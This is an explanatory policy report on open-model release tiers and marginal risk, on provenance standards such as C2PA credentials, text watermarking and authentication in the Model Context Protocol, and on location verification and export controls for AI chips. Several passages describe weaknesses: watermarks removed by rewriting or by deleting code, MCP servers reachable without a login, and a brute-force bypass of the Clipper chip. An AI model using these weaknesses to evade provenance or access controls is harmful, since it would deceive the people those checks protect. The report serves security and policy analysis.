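DeepSeek's model is as dangerous as it was at the beginning, but the company can now publish it without the committee's approval. An L1 release cannot raise the limit for the next one, because it is weaker than a model already available. But any release that beats the best open model does raise the limit, whether it comes from DeepSeek after an L2 review or from a company with no safety policy. If five companies in turn each improved on the best open model by four points, no single release would add much to what was available, but together they would raise the limit from 50 to 70.

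The boundary between L2 and L3 moves too. If the best closed model's score rose from 80 to 90, an unpublished DeepSeek model that scored 82 would drop from L3 to L2.

DeepSeek's limits on acceptable risk could stop this process, but only for models in the upper tiers. If a score of 65 crossed one of those limits, DeepSeek should refuse to publish a model that scored 68. But if a competitor published a model that scored 70, DeepSeek's model would fall into L1 and need to pass only the ordinary safety assessments.

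One reasonable argument for releasing a model's weights is that, if anyone can already download a stronger model, withholding the weaker one protects almost nobody and deprives honest users of its benefits. The American government used this idea, called marginal risk, in 2024. The GPT-2 case had already shown that a company achieves little by withholding a model that others have copied.

A weaker model can still add danger if it is much cheaper or easier to run. In AISI's tests, DeepSeek's V4-Pro was less capable than GLM-5.2, but a long attack attempt with it cost about a fortieth as much, so an attacker could make many more attempts for the same money. DeepSeek could address this by comparing cost as well as ability, or by applying the same risk limits to every tier, although it would then sometimes withhold a model that added very little danger.

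### What one country's rule can achieve

Chinese companies published the most capable open models of 2026, which limits what American law can do about them. An American rule on release would not have applied to GLM-5.3 or Kimi K3. A ban on using Chinese models would mainly affect businesses that obey it. Washington can try to slow Chinese developers with export controls on chips, but it has little power over whether they publish a model once they have trained it.

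A rule in one country delays an ability only until a developer elsewhere publishes a model that has it. Suppose Chinese companies are ready to publish a model with a certain ability in August and American companies in September. An American ban would not delay the ability's arrival, and a Chinese ban would delay it by a month. A longer delay would require both countries to agree to a ban, and it would last only until a developer in a third country caught up.

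China could therefore do more than the United States by acting alone. In his Shanghai speech, Xi promoted open source but also warned about AI, and The Wire China suggests that limits may now be necessary. But open models have won Chinese companies users around the world, and if Beijing limited them, it would give up some of that advantage while American companies kept selling closed models. Amodei recognises that safety tests would have to be global to work. He thinks China might cooperate at least on biological weapons, because they threaten China too.

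Even a month's delay could help if defenders had access to the closed models in the meantime. Mediafax reproduces a summary of a study of 13 American companies that received Mythos Preview in April. Each disclosed about 36 more flaws a month than expected, based on a comparison with 267 Chinese technology companies that had no access. At that rate, the 13 companies would disclose roughly 470 more flaws in an extra month. The real benefit may be much smaller, because Anthropic chose the companies. The increase also fell from about 120 per cent to 40 per cent when the researchers compared them with 26 large companies outside China instead.

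## 2021 to 2026: identity and provenance standards for AI agents and media

An image from an AI model can look like a photograph, and a request from an AI agent can look like one from a person. *Provenance* is a verifiable record of where content, or an action by software, came from. Engineers have been writing provenance standards for media since 2021 and identity rules for agents since about 2025. Many media and agent systems already in use lack these protections.

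### How content credentials work

In February 2021 Adobe, Microsoft, the BBC and other organisations founded the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). Its standard describes a *content credential*, a signed record that travels with a file. The technical specification, C2PA's *Content Credentials*, sets out the main parts, which work together as follows:

1. A camera, editing program or AI model writes statements about the file, for instance that a model generated it.
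2. The device or program calculates a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, and adds it to the statements.
3. It signs the whole record with a secret key.
4. A viewer's software recalculates the hash, checks the signature and shows who signed.
5. If someone edits the file with compatible software, the software adds a new signed record to the history.

The signature proves who made the statements, but not that they are true. A camera could correctly sign a photograph of a screen showing a fake. C2PA (2025) also acknowledges that the history can have gaps, because people may edit a file with software that does not update the record.

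The hash stops matching when a website compresses the image, and many sites delete the credential. Publishers can prepare for this by storing a copy of the credential in an online registry, along with a *fingerprint*, a code based on how the image looks. They can also hide a watermark in the image. Software that later finds the image without its credential can use the fingerprint or the watermark to look up the copy. imgkey's *Hard bindings vs soft bindings*, a guide on an anonymous website, describes what usually survives.

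| Change to the image | Hash | Fingerprint or watermark |
|---|---|---|
| None | Matches | Matches |
| Compressed again | Fails | Matches |
| Cropped by 10 per cent | Fails | Usually matches |
| Edited into something different | Fails | Fails |

### How watermarks work

An image generator can add a watermark by slightly changing many pixels in a pattern that people cannot see but a detector can find. A text generator has to put the watermark in its choice of words. In one published method, a secret key divides the possible next words into two halves at each step, and the generator slightly favours one half. A detector with the key then counts the favoured words.

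About half the words in ordinary text would be favoured ones. If the share in watermarked text is 65 per cent, a 200-word passage would contain about 130 favoured words, and fewer than one in 10,000 ordinary passages of that length would have at least that many by chance. A 20-word watermarked passage would contain about 13, but roughly one in eight ordinary passages of that length would have at least that many. The method therefore works poorly on short messages. Translating or thoroughly rewriting a text removes the watermark.

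The developer of a closed model can add watermarks on its own servers, where users cannot interfere, but someone who runs an open model can often turn watermarking off. The original Stable Diffusion software, for example, added its watermark in a separate step, which users could delete from the code.

Support for these methods is growing but patchy. Leica sold the first camera with built-in content credentials in 2023, and in 2025 Google's Pixel 10 phones began attaching them to every photograph. OpenAI has attached them to generated images since 2024, and Google puts its own watermark, SynthID, in images from its models. Support is weaker on social media. According to imgkey's *How Content Credentials work*, by mid-2026 LinkedIn and TikTok kept credentials on most uploads, X removed them by default, and Meta's practice varied between its services. If so, a photograph can lose its credential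 the first time someone posts it.

### The EU's marking duties

Article 50(2) of the European Union's AI Act requires companies to mark synthetic audio, images, video and text in a machine-readable form. Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026) gives the compliance dates as amended in July. Systems placed on the market on or after 2 August 2026 had to comply from that day, and older systems by 2 December. An earlier version of the amendments, described by the law firm CMS, would have given older systems until February 2027.

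The law firm Cobalt notes that companies do not have to mark content in circulation before 2 August, although the European Commission recommends doing so where technically feasible. Older systems could also keep producing unmarked content for four more months. The Commission published a voluntary code of practice in June but adopted its guidelines only on 20 July, less than two weeks before the first deadline.

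Fines for breaking the rules can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to the Luxembourg business federation FEDIL. The marking duty exempts tools that only assist with editing. Net Influencer's *The EU AI Act and the Creator Economy* explains that people who use AI to make deepfakes of real people have a separate duty to disclose that they did so, with lighter requirements for satire and art. The disclosure duty had no grace period.

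### Connecting agents to other systems

An agent that books meetings or searches company records has to connect to other software. In November 2024 Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common set of rules for such connections. A program called an MCP server offers a list of tools, such as one that searches a customer database, and describes each in ordinary language. The model reads the descriptions and chooses a tool. The agent's software then sends a request to the server, which carries it out and returns the result.

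Agent-to-agent protocols let one agent pass work to another. Google announced the best-known example, Agent2Agent, in April 2025. Each agent publishes a "card" listing its skills, its address and the credentials a caller needs. At first, agents had to obtain those credentials outside the protocol, and a caller had no standard way to detect a forged card. A version released that July let owners sign their agents' cards.

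The first version of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) had no standard way to check who was calling (authentication) or decide what the caller could do (authorization). The protocol's *Overview* (2024) stated that these were "not currently part of the core MCP specification", though developers could add their own methods. In *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) connect this to the protocol's origins as a way to link programs on one computer. A server that only its owner's computer can reach has less need for a login.

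Four months later, the project's new rules, Model Context Protocol (2025), adopted OAuth 2.1, a version of a widely used login standard. With OAuth, a user logs in to a service such as a calendar and approves certain permissions. The service then gives the agent's software an *access token*, a code that lets it use those permissions without the user's password. Servers that used OAuth had to reject expired tokens, but the rules made authorization optional.

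Later versions fixed particular weaknesses. In June 2025, Model Context Protocol (2025) required agents' software to state which server a token was for, so that a malicious server could not obtain a token for a different one. From November, agents could ask for extra permissions when they needed them instead of requesting them all at the start. In July 2026, Model Context Protocol (2026) announced a version that made agents' software check where a login response came from before accepting it.

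MCP was already spreading when its OAuth rules came out on 26 March 2025. *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025) counted 4,774 servers in the largest directory the next day. Many of these ran only on their users' own computers, so the number open to strangers was much smaller.

Techzine's *Rapid adoption of AI agents exposes structural weakness in MCP* attributes the weakness to security arriving after companies had already built MCP deeply into their systems. The delay probably did some harm, but most of MCP's growth came after security was added. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports that monthly downloads of MCP development software quadrupled in 2026, passing 400 million by July. Most developers who left out authentication in 2026 could have used OAuth, but it was optional.

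### How many servers have no login

Censys' *MCP Servers on the Internet* reports that the company's scanners found 12,520 MCP services on 28 April 2026 and more than 21,000 by 6 May. The scanners had been running for only a few days, so much of the increase may reflect better searching. About 90 services advertised tools with names such as "run_command", which suggests a stranger could use them to control the host computer. Censys did not try the tools, and some of the services may have been tests or traps for hackers.

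Researchers have used several methods to find out how many servers lack protection. *Exposing the Unseen* (Goldberg) checked a sample of servers by hand after a July 2025 scan. Zhou and colleagues contacted thousands of live servers, while *Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) tested fewer in more detail. *Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) searched the source code of servers in the official registry for signs of weakness.

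| Study | Servers examined | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Goldberg, 2025 | 119 | All showed their list of tools without a login |
| Zhou and colleagues, 2026 | 7,973 | 40.55% had no authentication |
| Padilla, 2026 | 414 | 91.8% did not use OAuth |
| Kraishan, 2026 | 14,353 | 9.57% had code that appeared to allow access without a login |

The results differ partly because the studies measured different things. A server without OAuth may still require a password or a fixed key. Counting the 29 per cent of servers that used a fixed key or token, about 70 per cent of those in Zhou and colleagues' study lacked OAuth, which is the figure to compare with Padilla's 91.8 per cent. Kraishan's registry also includes many programs that were not on the open Internet.

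The best estimate for servers on the open Internet is probably Zhou and colleagues' 40 per cent, because they contacted the most live servers and looked for any kind of authentication. They also examined a random selection of the servers that had none. Most were tests or demonstrations with no sensitive data, but one gave anyone access to more than 5,000 customer records, including names, phone numbers and addresses.

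Zhou and colleagues found at least one flaw in each of the 119 servers with OAuth that they were able to test thoroughly, so having a login did not make a server safe.

### What an agent would have to prove

Suppose a woman asks an AI agent to book a hotel for less than €200, and her agent has a second agent handle the payment. Before accepting the booking, the hotel needs to know who will be responsible if something goes wrong, what the agents are allowed to do, and whether the woman has withdrawn her permission.

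A name alone cannot establish who is responsible for an agent. Kraishan found that 4.2 per cent of registered MCP servers with more than one version had moved to a different host while keeping the same registry identity, and the protocol did not warn existing users. Some of these moves were surely innocent, but a criminal who took over a trusted name could also switch hosts without users being warned. An identifier would have to link the agent to a verified person or company.

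Permissions also must not broaden when one agent passes work to another. The second agent should be able to pay this hotel up to €200 but not use the woman's card anywhere else. Ordinary access tokens often give broader permissions, such as access to a whole mailbox, and may not record every agent in the chain.

If a token lasts an hour, an agent may keep its access for up to an hour after the user withdraws permission. The hotel could instead check every request with the token's issuer. Withdrawal would then take effect immediately, but the issuer would learn about all the agent's dealings, and bookings would fail whenever the issuer was offline.

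Media standards have a similar problem. In 2025 a photographer got a Nikon camera to sign an image it should not have signed, and Nikon revoked the certificates it had issued for that camera model. The revocation was reasonable, but it also cast doubt on authentic photographs signed with the same certificates.

*Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, February 2026) proposed a US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) project to apply existing identity standards to AI agents. According to Hogan Lovells' *Shaping the future of AI security*, NIST would demonstrate possible methods in a laboratory and publish a practical guide. The proposal drew more than 600 formal responses, according to the announcement of Galluzzo's November 2026 talk, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*.

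NIST's project covers agents inside organisations, where an employer already controls the accounts and can close them. The hotel's task is harder because it has no existing relationship with the agent or its owner. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many Internet standards, has a group working on signatures that automated visitors can attach to web requests. These could show which company runs an agent, but not necessarily which customer it is working for.

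### Is this the early Internet again?

Content credentials have the same difficulty as DNSSEC, the system for signing Internet names. Credentials help only if the camera signs the photograph, the platform keeps the record and the viewer checks it. If 30 per cent of photographs have credentials, 50 per cent of uploads preserve them, 20 per cent of viewers check them and the three rates are independent, credentials help in only 3 per cent of viewings. Until nearly all genuine photographs have credentials, a missing credential is also weak evidence that an image is fake.

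Agent identifiers would also offer early adopters little reward. A hotel gains little by checking them while few agents have one, and until hotels check, an agent's owner has little reason to get one. But adding a login to an MCP server is more like adding HTTPS to a website. Common agent software already supports OAuth, so the server's owner can keep strangers out the same day.

A few companies also have more influence over agents than anyone had over the early Internet. Many people use agents from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google or Microsoft. If these companies warned users before connecting to a server without a login, the server's owner would have a reason to add one, much as Chrome's warnings encouraged websites to adopt HTTPS. The companies would have to exempt harmless servers, such as those that provide only public weather data.

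Hosting companies can change many servers at once. *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem* (2026) examined 179 addresses from two public registries and found that Cloudflare hosted 85.5 per cent of the servers it could reach. Of the servers on commercial hosting platforms, 94.6 per cent required OAuth. But this small sample probably exaggerates how concentrated hosting is. In Censys' much larger scan, Amazon was the biggest host, with only 22.4 per cent of services.

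Developers may not adopt updates even when maintainers can send them. *A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (2025) examined 8,401 MCP projects and classed more than half as abandoned or of low value. It also found that many clients, the programs that connect agents to servers, still used an outdated connection method after MCP's maintainers had advised developers to stop using it. Only 27.9 per cent of clients had adopted the replacement.

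Censys found that 89.4 per cent of services reported the March 2025 version of MCP more than a year after its release. This figure may overstate how outdated the services were, because an MCP server that supports several versions normally answers with the one the caller requests, and Censys mistakenly believed that March 2025 was the latest. Padilla found that 41.6 per cent of servers disappeared within three days, so new servers with safer settings could replace old ones quickly.

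### The risk of choosing the wrong standard

MCP's history shows why a standard can come too early. The March 2025 rules recommended dynamic client registration, which lets any agent's software register with a server automatically. This was convenient because developers cannot know in advance which servers their users will want. But attackers can register too, and Zhou and colleagues found that 96.6 per cent of the servers they tested in depth had flaws in how they handled it. In July 2026 the project deprecated the method in favour of another.

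If a government had made the March 2025 rules compulsory, it might have forced developers to keep using a method that the project gave up 16 months later. A simpler rule, that a server strangers can reach should refuse them unless its owner deliberately chooses otherwise, would have lasted longer. Anthropic could probably have included this rule from the start. The Internet's designers lacked practical encryption, but OAuth had been in common use for more than a decade by 2024.

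The project now has a regular process for making such changes. Model Context Protocol's *A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP* (2026) announces two versions a year, with the next due on 30 March 2027. Developers must finish their proposals for that version by mid-January. Anyone who misses the deadline can try again for September, so missing it would delay a proposal by six months but not rule it out. The project also gives developers at least twelve months before it removes an old feature, which makes upgrades easier to plan but leaves weak methods in use for longer.

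An identity standard could also make surveillance easier. If every agent carried one permanent identifier linked to its owner, companies could combine records of what the owner read, bought and asked about. A safer design would give the agent a different identifier for each website and reveal the owner's name only after a serious complaint. Deciding this early would be best, because companies that come to depend on tracking will resist losing it.

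Photographers face a similar danger if a credential reveals their name or location to a hostile government. C2PA's rules reduce this risk by letting people remove particular statements from a credential. According to C2PA's guidance, the new credential records that something has been removed. Removal protects a photographer only if the editing software offers the option and she remembers to use it.

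### What engineers can add later

| What lacks protection | Who can add it later | What they cannot undo |
|---|---|---|
| An MCP server without a login | Its owner or hosting company | Copies of data that strangers have taken |
| A closed model without a watermark | Its developer | Unmarked content already in circulation |
| An open model without a watermark | Only the people running each copy | Unmarked content already in circulation |
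| A camera without credentials | Its maker, if the hardware can keep a signing key safe | Unsigned photographs already taken |

A publisher can attach a credential to an old image, but the credential proves only who vouches for the image now, not that a camera took it. A developer could still recognise some unmarked images from its model, but only if it had started keeping fingerprints of the model's output before the images spread.

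Companies also have to record agents' actions as they happen. If a server lets an agent delete a file without checking who sent the agent, a better identity standard the following year will not reveal who was responsible.

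## 2022 to 2026: building controls into AI chips

The United States has restricted exports of its best AI chips since 2022, and smugglers have moved large numbers of them to China. Congress has been debating controls for the chips themselves, but every month companies sell more chips without them. Software can work out roughly where a chip is years after its sale, but only the factory can give the chip a secret key that its owner cannot copy.

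A *hardware-enabled mechanism* is a feature of a chip, its housing or its firmware (the built-in software that runs a device) that lets someone verify or limit how the chip is used. Such mechanisms might one day also help governments check whether other governments are complying with an AI treaty.

### How restricted chips reach China

In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs US export controls, began requiring a licence to sell the most advanced AI chips to China. Nvidia, which designs most of the world's AI chips, responded with weaker versions that stayed within the limits, which BIS tightened a year later. The government has also loosened its policy at times, as in December 2025, when it agreed to let approved Chinese customers buy Nvidia's H200, an older but still powerful chip. By 11 May 2026, it had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese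 buyers, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). None had shipped by then, and Nvidia later halted its H200 shipments to China.

Other chips were smuggled. In Tavenner's interview *Should We Track AI Chips?* (2026), Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) explains that a chip may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user, and that smugglers can divert it at each sale. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* mentions a New York Times report of a vendor in Shenzhen arranging a shipment worth over $100 million.

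Nobody knows how many chips smugglers have moved to China, because researchers have to guess how much smuggling goes undetected. Prosecutors and journalists have exposed just over ten schemes, which give only a minimum. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand smuggled chips reached China in 2024, with a middle figure of 140,000. A later estimate that Tavenner cites puts the total for 2024 and 2025 at more than 450,000, enough for one or two of the largest AI supercomputers of early 2026.

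Nvidia now acknowledges that its chips are being smuggled. On 3 December 2026 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." He said Nvidia had obeyed the export rules (Mollman, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, 2026) and attributed the smuggling to a supply chain too complicated to track (The Korea Times, *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing*, 2026).

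BIS has few ways to follow a chip after its first sale. It can inspect a customer's site, but Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes BIS's resources as extremely constrained. Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025) relays a Reuters report that US authorities had hidden location trackers in some high-risk shipments. A smuggler who finds a tracker can throw it away, but a check that involves the chip itself would be harder to get rid of.

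### Which controls have to come first

Two reports published in January 2024 were among the first detailed proposals for building controls into AI chips. In *Secure, Governable Chips*, CNAS suggested that chips could carry secure features for reporting or limiting their use, and noted that many chips already had some of the parts needed. Phones and games consoles, for example, start only with software their makers have signed. But engineers would have to strengthen these features to make them reliable against a government that owned the chips and had time to take them apart.

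The other report, by the research organisation RAND, examined two ways to limit what a buyer could do with exported chips. Under "offline licensing", a chip would stop after a set amount of work unless its owner installed a new licence, a short signed code that could be installed without an Internet connection. Under the "fixed set" method, a chip could exchange data at high speed only with a fixed group of other chips. A buyer could still use small groups but could not easily combine thousands of chips to train a frontier model.

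These proposals do not all have the same deadline.

| Mechanism | What it does | When someone can add it |
|---|---|---|
| Location check | Estimates where a chip is from how quickly it replies | Before or after sale, if the chip has a secure identity |
| Secure identity | Gives each chip a secret key that its owner cannot copy | During design and manufacture |
| Usage licence | Stops the chip unless its owner renews permission | The enforcing circuits before manufacture, the terms later |
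| Fixed set | Limits which other chips it can work with at high speed | During design and manufacture |
| Tamper resistance | Erases the key or disables the chip if someone opens it | Mostly during manufacture and assembly |

A manufacturer can try to enforce a usage limit with software alone, but owners have an incentive to remove it. In February 2021 Nvidia launched a graphics card, the RTX 3060, that slowed down when it detected someone mining the cryptocurrency Ethereum. A month later, the company accidentally published software that lifted the limit, and by May 2022 independent programmers had found a way around it on most such cards. These were hobbyists and small businesses trying to earn a little more from a cheap card, whereas a government that wanted to train military AI could spend far more on removing a limit.

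Researchers later looked for hardware that could enforce rules that had not yet been written. In 2025 Petrie, Aarne, Ammann and Dalrymple described "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees". Their design would put a secure processor beside the AI chip to check the chip's work against a set of rules, and enclose both in a case that responded to tampering. Owners or governments could update the rules if enough of the agreed parties approved.

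This design would preserve option value because governments could wait for evidence before deciding what the processor should enforce, although designers would have to add it early. It would also make every chip more complicated before anyone knew whether a rule was needed, which is the problem Croy saw in paying for flexibility early. Because the processor could enforce any rule, including a bad one, buyers would have to trust whoever approved the updates.

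### The Clipper chip and the fear of back doors

Opponents of controls on chips often cite the Clipper chip, a failed American scheme that the White House announced in April 1993. The NSA had designed the chip to encrypt telephone calls. The manufacturer would give each chip a unique key, and two government agencies would each hold half of that key. Police with legal authority to tap a call could collect both halves and listen.

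To make this possible, each chip started a call by sending a block of data that identified the chip and contained an encrypted copy of the key for that call. The receiving chip would not decrypt the call until it checked the block against a 16-bit code, which has only 65,536 possible values. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed that a user could send made-up blocks until one passed. This took 65,536 attempts on average, or roughly 40 minutes with the equipment he tested. The user could then make strongly encrypted calls that the police could not decrypt. Few people bought Clipper phones in any case, since other encryption was available without a government key, and within about three years the government had effectively abandoned the chip.

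Nvidia used this example in August 2025, after Chinese regulators summoned the company to explain alleged security risks in a chip it sold in China. Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors and argued that a remote "kill switch" would give hackers and hostile governments a permanent weakness to exploit.

A serious objection to usage licences is that whoever holds the signing key decides whether the chips keep working, and anyone who stole the key could issue unlimited licences to smugglers. With RAND's offline version, nobody could send a signal that stopped a hospital's chips overnight, but the hospital would still depend on someone to renew its licence.

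The objection applies much less to a location check, which does not have to read the owner's data or be able to stop the chip. The NSA kept the Clipper chip's encryption method secret, and an outsider found a weakness in the surrounding system once he could examine a device. Given that history, engineers would be wise to let outsiders test a location check before a law depends on it.

### Measuring distance with a clock

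*Location verification* means checking where a chip is. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, recommends doing this by measuring the delay in signals to and from the chip. This method is less precise than satellite positioning, but it is precise enough to enforce export controls. It is also harder to fake, because a chip's owner can feed false signals to a satellite positioning system.

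The method works as follows:

1. A trusted server, whose position is known, sends the chip a random number.
2. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends it back.
3. The server checks the signature and measures how long the reply took.
4. It calculates the greatest distance that the messages could have covered in that time.

Light travels about 300,000 km a second in empty space and about two-thirds as fast in glass fibre, or about 200 km per millisecond. If a signal takes *r* milliseconds to reach the chip and return, the chip can be no more than 100*r* km away, because the signal covers the distance twice. A 10-millisecond round trip means the chip is within 1,000 km.

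An owner can delay a chip's reply to make the chip look farther away but cannot send the reply faster than light. Suppose a company says its chips are in Kuala Lumpur, about 300 km from a trusted server in Singapore, but they might really be in Shenzhen, about 2,600 km from it. A round trip between the server and Shenzhen takes at least 26 milliseconds over fibre, and about 17 even by radio, which travels at nearly the speed of light. If the server gets a reply within 10 milliseconds, the chip isn't in Shenzhen or anywhere else in China.

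A slow reply narrows down the chip's location much less. If a reply takes 40 milliseconds, the chip could be anywhere within 4,000 km, which includes both cities. The server can repeat the test and keep the fastest result, which is the one least delayed by congestion. If replies are always slow, BIS might have a reason to send an inspector.

Geography limits the method too. Hanoi is less than 200 km from the Chinese border, so a server there could show that a chip is outside China only if the chip's reply arrived in under two milliseconds. Ordinary network equipment and the chip's signing process could easily add that much delay.

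The location check works only if the secret key cannot be copied out of the chip. The smuggler in the example could leave a small computer in Kuala Lumpur to answer messages quickly, but without the key it could not sign the random number. It would have to send the number to the chip in Shenzhen and wait for the signature. If the smuggler could copy the key, the computer could sign by itself, and the real chip could be anywhere. Software can add a location check later, but the check is only as secure as the hardware the chip was built with.

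### What a location check misses

In 2026 Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen published CSET's report *Tracking AI Chips*. They compared several ways of locating a chip, including inspections, inventory software, satellite positioning, and timing methods like the one above. They asked whether each was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Tavenner reports that only in-person inspections and timing checks met all four conditions. Video inspections and examinations of chips mailed in by their owners failed on security.

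CSET then simulated more than ten million scenarios with different assumptions about cost and smuggling. Physical inspections did not detect more diverted chips per dollar than timing checks in any of them. Running so many scenarios makes the result less dependent on any one assumption, though they all came from the same model. Feldgoise recommends inspections as a supplement, especially when a timing check has raised suspicions, and says that timing checks also have serious limitations.

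A location check shows where a chip is but not who is using it. A Chinese company can rent time on chips in Malaysia, and the check will correctly place those chips in Malaysia. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* makes this objection with the example of a server in Singapore, which could be running ordinary cloud services for an American company or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China.

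In mid-November 2026 BIS tried to close this gap with a rule on remote access. Companies now need a licence to export advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, according to Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*. The licence requirement may help BIS refuse suspicious buyers, but BIS cannot use a location check to detect whether an approved buyer later rents the chips to someone it should not.

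Inspectors also learn little from a check when a chip does not respond. The chip may be broken, switched off, offline or in a smuggler's data centre. If a company buys 10,000 chips and 9,900 respond, inspectors can ask to see the other 100. But if 4,000 do not respond because the company keeps them offline for security, the check has not narrowed the search much. A chip that passes a check can also be shipped elsewhere within days, so the checks have to continue for as long as the chip is worth stealing.

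### What a year's delay costs

Since companies keep buying AI chips, a mechanism that comes late misses everything sold before it. Suppose that total AI computing power doubles every *d* months, and that from a certain date every new chip has some new mechanism. Ignoring retirements, the share of computing power without the mechanism *t* months later is

2^(−*t*/*d*).

Epoch AI estimated in early 2026 that the total had been doubling about every seven months. At that rate, even if nobody changes or removes any old chips, the unprotected share falls to 50 per cent after seven months, 30 per cent after a year and 9 per cent after two years.

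But growth also means that every seven months of delay doubles the computing power that the mechanism misses. The following table sets today's total at 100 and shows the position three years from now.

| When the mechanism starts | Computing power without it | Share of the total after three years |
|---|---|---|
| Today | 100 | 3% |
| In 6 months | 181 | 5% |
| In 12 months | 328 | 9% |
| In 24 months | 1,077 | 30% |

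A two-year delay leaves almost eleven times as much computing power without the mechanism as starting today would. If growth slowed so that total computing power doubled only once a year, the same delay would only quadruple the amount, but old chips would remain important for longer. At that rate, even if the mechanism started today, 12.5 per cent of computing power would still lack it after three years.

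Whether the amount or the share matters more depends on the danger. A government worried about falling behind a rival can take some comfort from a falling share. The amount matters more if a dangerous task needs a fixed amount of computing power. If the 450,000 smuggled chips in the higher estimate can do such a task today, they will still be able to do it after companies elsewhere buy millions of better ones, and better algorithms may let fewer of them do it.

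The formula overstates the problem for location checks, since a software update could add them to chips already in use. It understates the problem for new circuits, because designers settle a chip's layout a year or more before it goes on sale. A requirement adopted in December 2026 might not affect any chips until 2028, and the number of chips without the new circuits would keep growing until then.

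Neither case is quite as final as publishing a model's weights. A government that misses one generation of chips can still add a secure feature to the next, though by then more chips without it will be in use. Owners also replace AI chips far sooner than the Internet's operators replaced its protocols, because new chips do more work for the same electricity.

### The Chip Security Act

In May 2025 Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican, introduced the Chip Security Act to require location checks on exported AI chips. As introduced, the bill gave the government 180 days after enactment to impose the requirement. Exporters would also have to report credible evidence that someone had diverted or tampered with their chips, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. Republican Bill Huizenga and Democrat Bill Foster sponsored a House version.

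The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a looser version in March 2026. Under the provisions quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), the Commerce Department would have a year instead of 180 days. It could also choose from several kinds of "chip security mechanism", including periodic audits at the customer's site, so it could comply without putting anything in a chip.

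Rehman, who admits to having no legal experience, argues that "periodic" audits need not be random, so a company that knew the date could bring its chips back, or borrow some, before the auditors arrived. Rehman also argues that the deadlines are too long. If the number of exported chips grows as fast as the total, the stock without the mechanism would grow by a factor of 3.3 during a one-year wait, compared with 1.8 during the original 180 days. Officials could act before the deadline, though.

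The bill applies when someone exports or re-exports a chip, or transfers it within a foreign country, so a chip already in a Malaysian data centre would not need a mechanism until somebody moved or sold it. The mechanism must also use techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" on the day the bill becomes law. This protects manufacturers from impossible demands, but it means the bill mostly requires what engineers could add later anyway. The provisions Rehman quotes do not require the stronger identity and tamper resistance that only a factory can provide.

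Opponents said that even the location requirement was impractical. Tech Policy Press argued that real-time tracking was "simply not feasible at scale", because companies install chips deep inside complicated systems in many countries. Real-time tracking would be demanding, but export controls don't need it, since a check every few days would reveal that 5,000 chips had left Singapore.

Representative Foster, a former physicist, gave a different account of what the industry believed. He said Nvidia had privately told him that his bill's tracking requirements were technically doable, although the industry opposed the bill, according to Newsroom America's 12 November 2026 summary of an MIT Technology Review report. Foster was not neutral, but independent research supports him. *Location Verification for AI Chips* had found that a software-only method seemed feasible and relatively cheap. Avellar's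 *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* also described a range of checks that could be ready in about a year.

If Foster's account is accurate, the claim of infeasibility resembles the tobacco companies' denials, because the company knew more than its industry was telling the public. One difference is that the companies that opposed the bill could also point to costs, security and lost sales, objections that do not depend on whether the technology works.

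### Adding location checks after the sale

On 30 November 2026, with Huang about to testify in Congress, Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to install its Fleet Intelligence software. Nvidia had introduced the software in 2025 as an optional tool for monitoring large collections of chips. Cloud providers in Southeast Asia already had to join a monitoring programme to become official Nvidia partners, according to a report covered in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*.

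Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software works on chips that customers already own. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) describes an open-source program that runs on the customer's servers, collects data about the chips and sends it to an Nvidia service. The program cannot change how the chips work. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) adds that the software uses communication delays and server data to judge whether chips are where they should be.

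This is good evidence that companies can add a location check to existing chips, but older hardware limits how strong the check can be. The software supports Nvidia's Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin data-centre chips. According to TecnoAndroid, it can use cryptography to confirm a chip's identity and configuration only on Blackwell and Vera Rubin. Hopper includes the H100, which Nvidia launched in 2022, and the H200, so many powerful chips get only the weaker check.

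Nvidia had no legal power over chips it had already sold, but it could make customers want to cooperate. Neoclouds need more chips, and many hope for favourable treatment when supplies are short. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at a company that supplies Nvidia systems in Malaysia, told Martin that his company would certainly install the software if doing so helped its customers get approval for chips. He also worried that the new export rules would slow down honest customers and cast suspicion on a whole region. Google and Yahoo had used similar influence when they made bulk senders sign their email.

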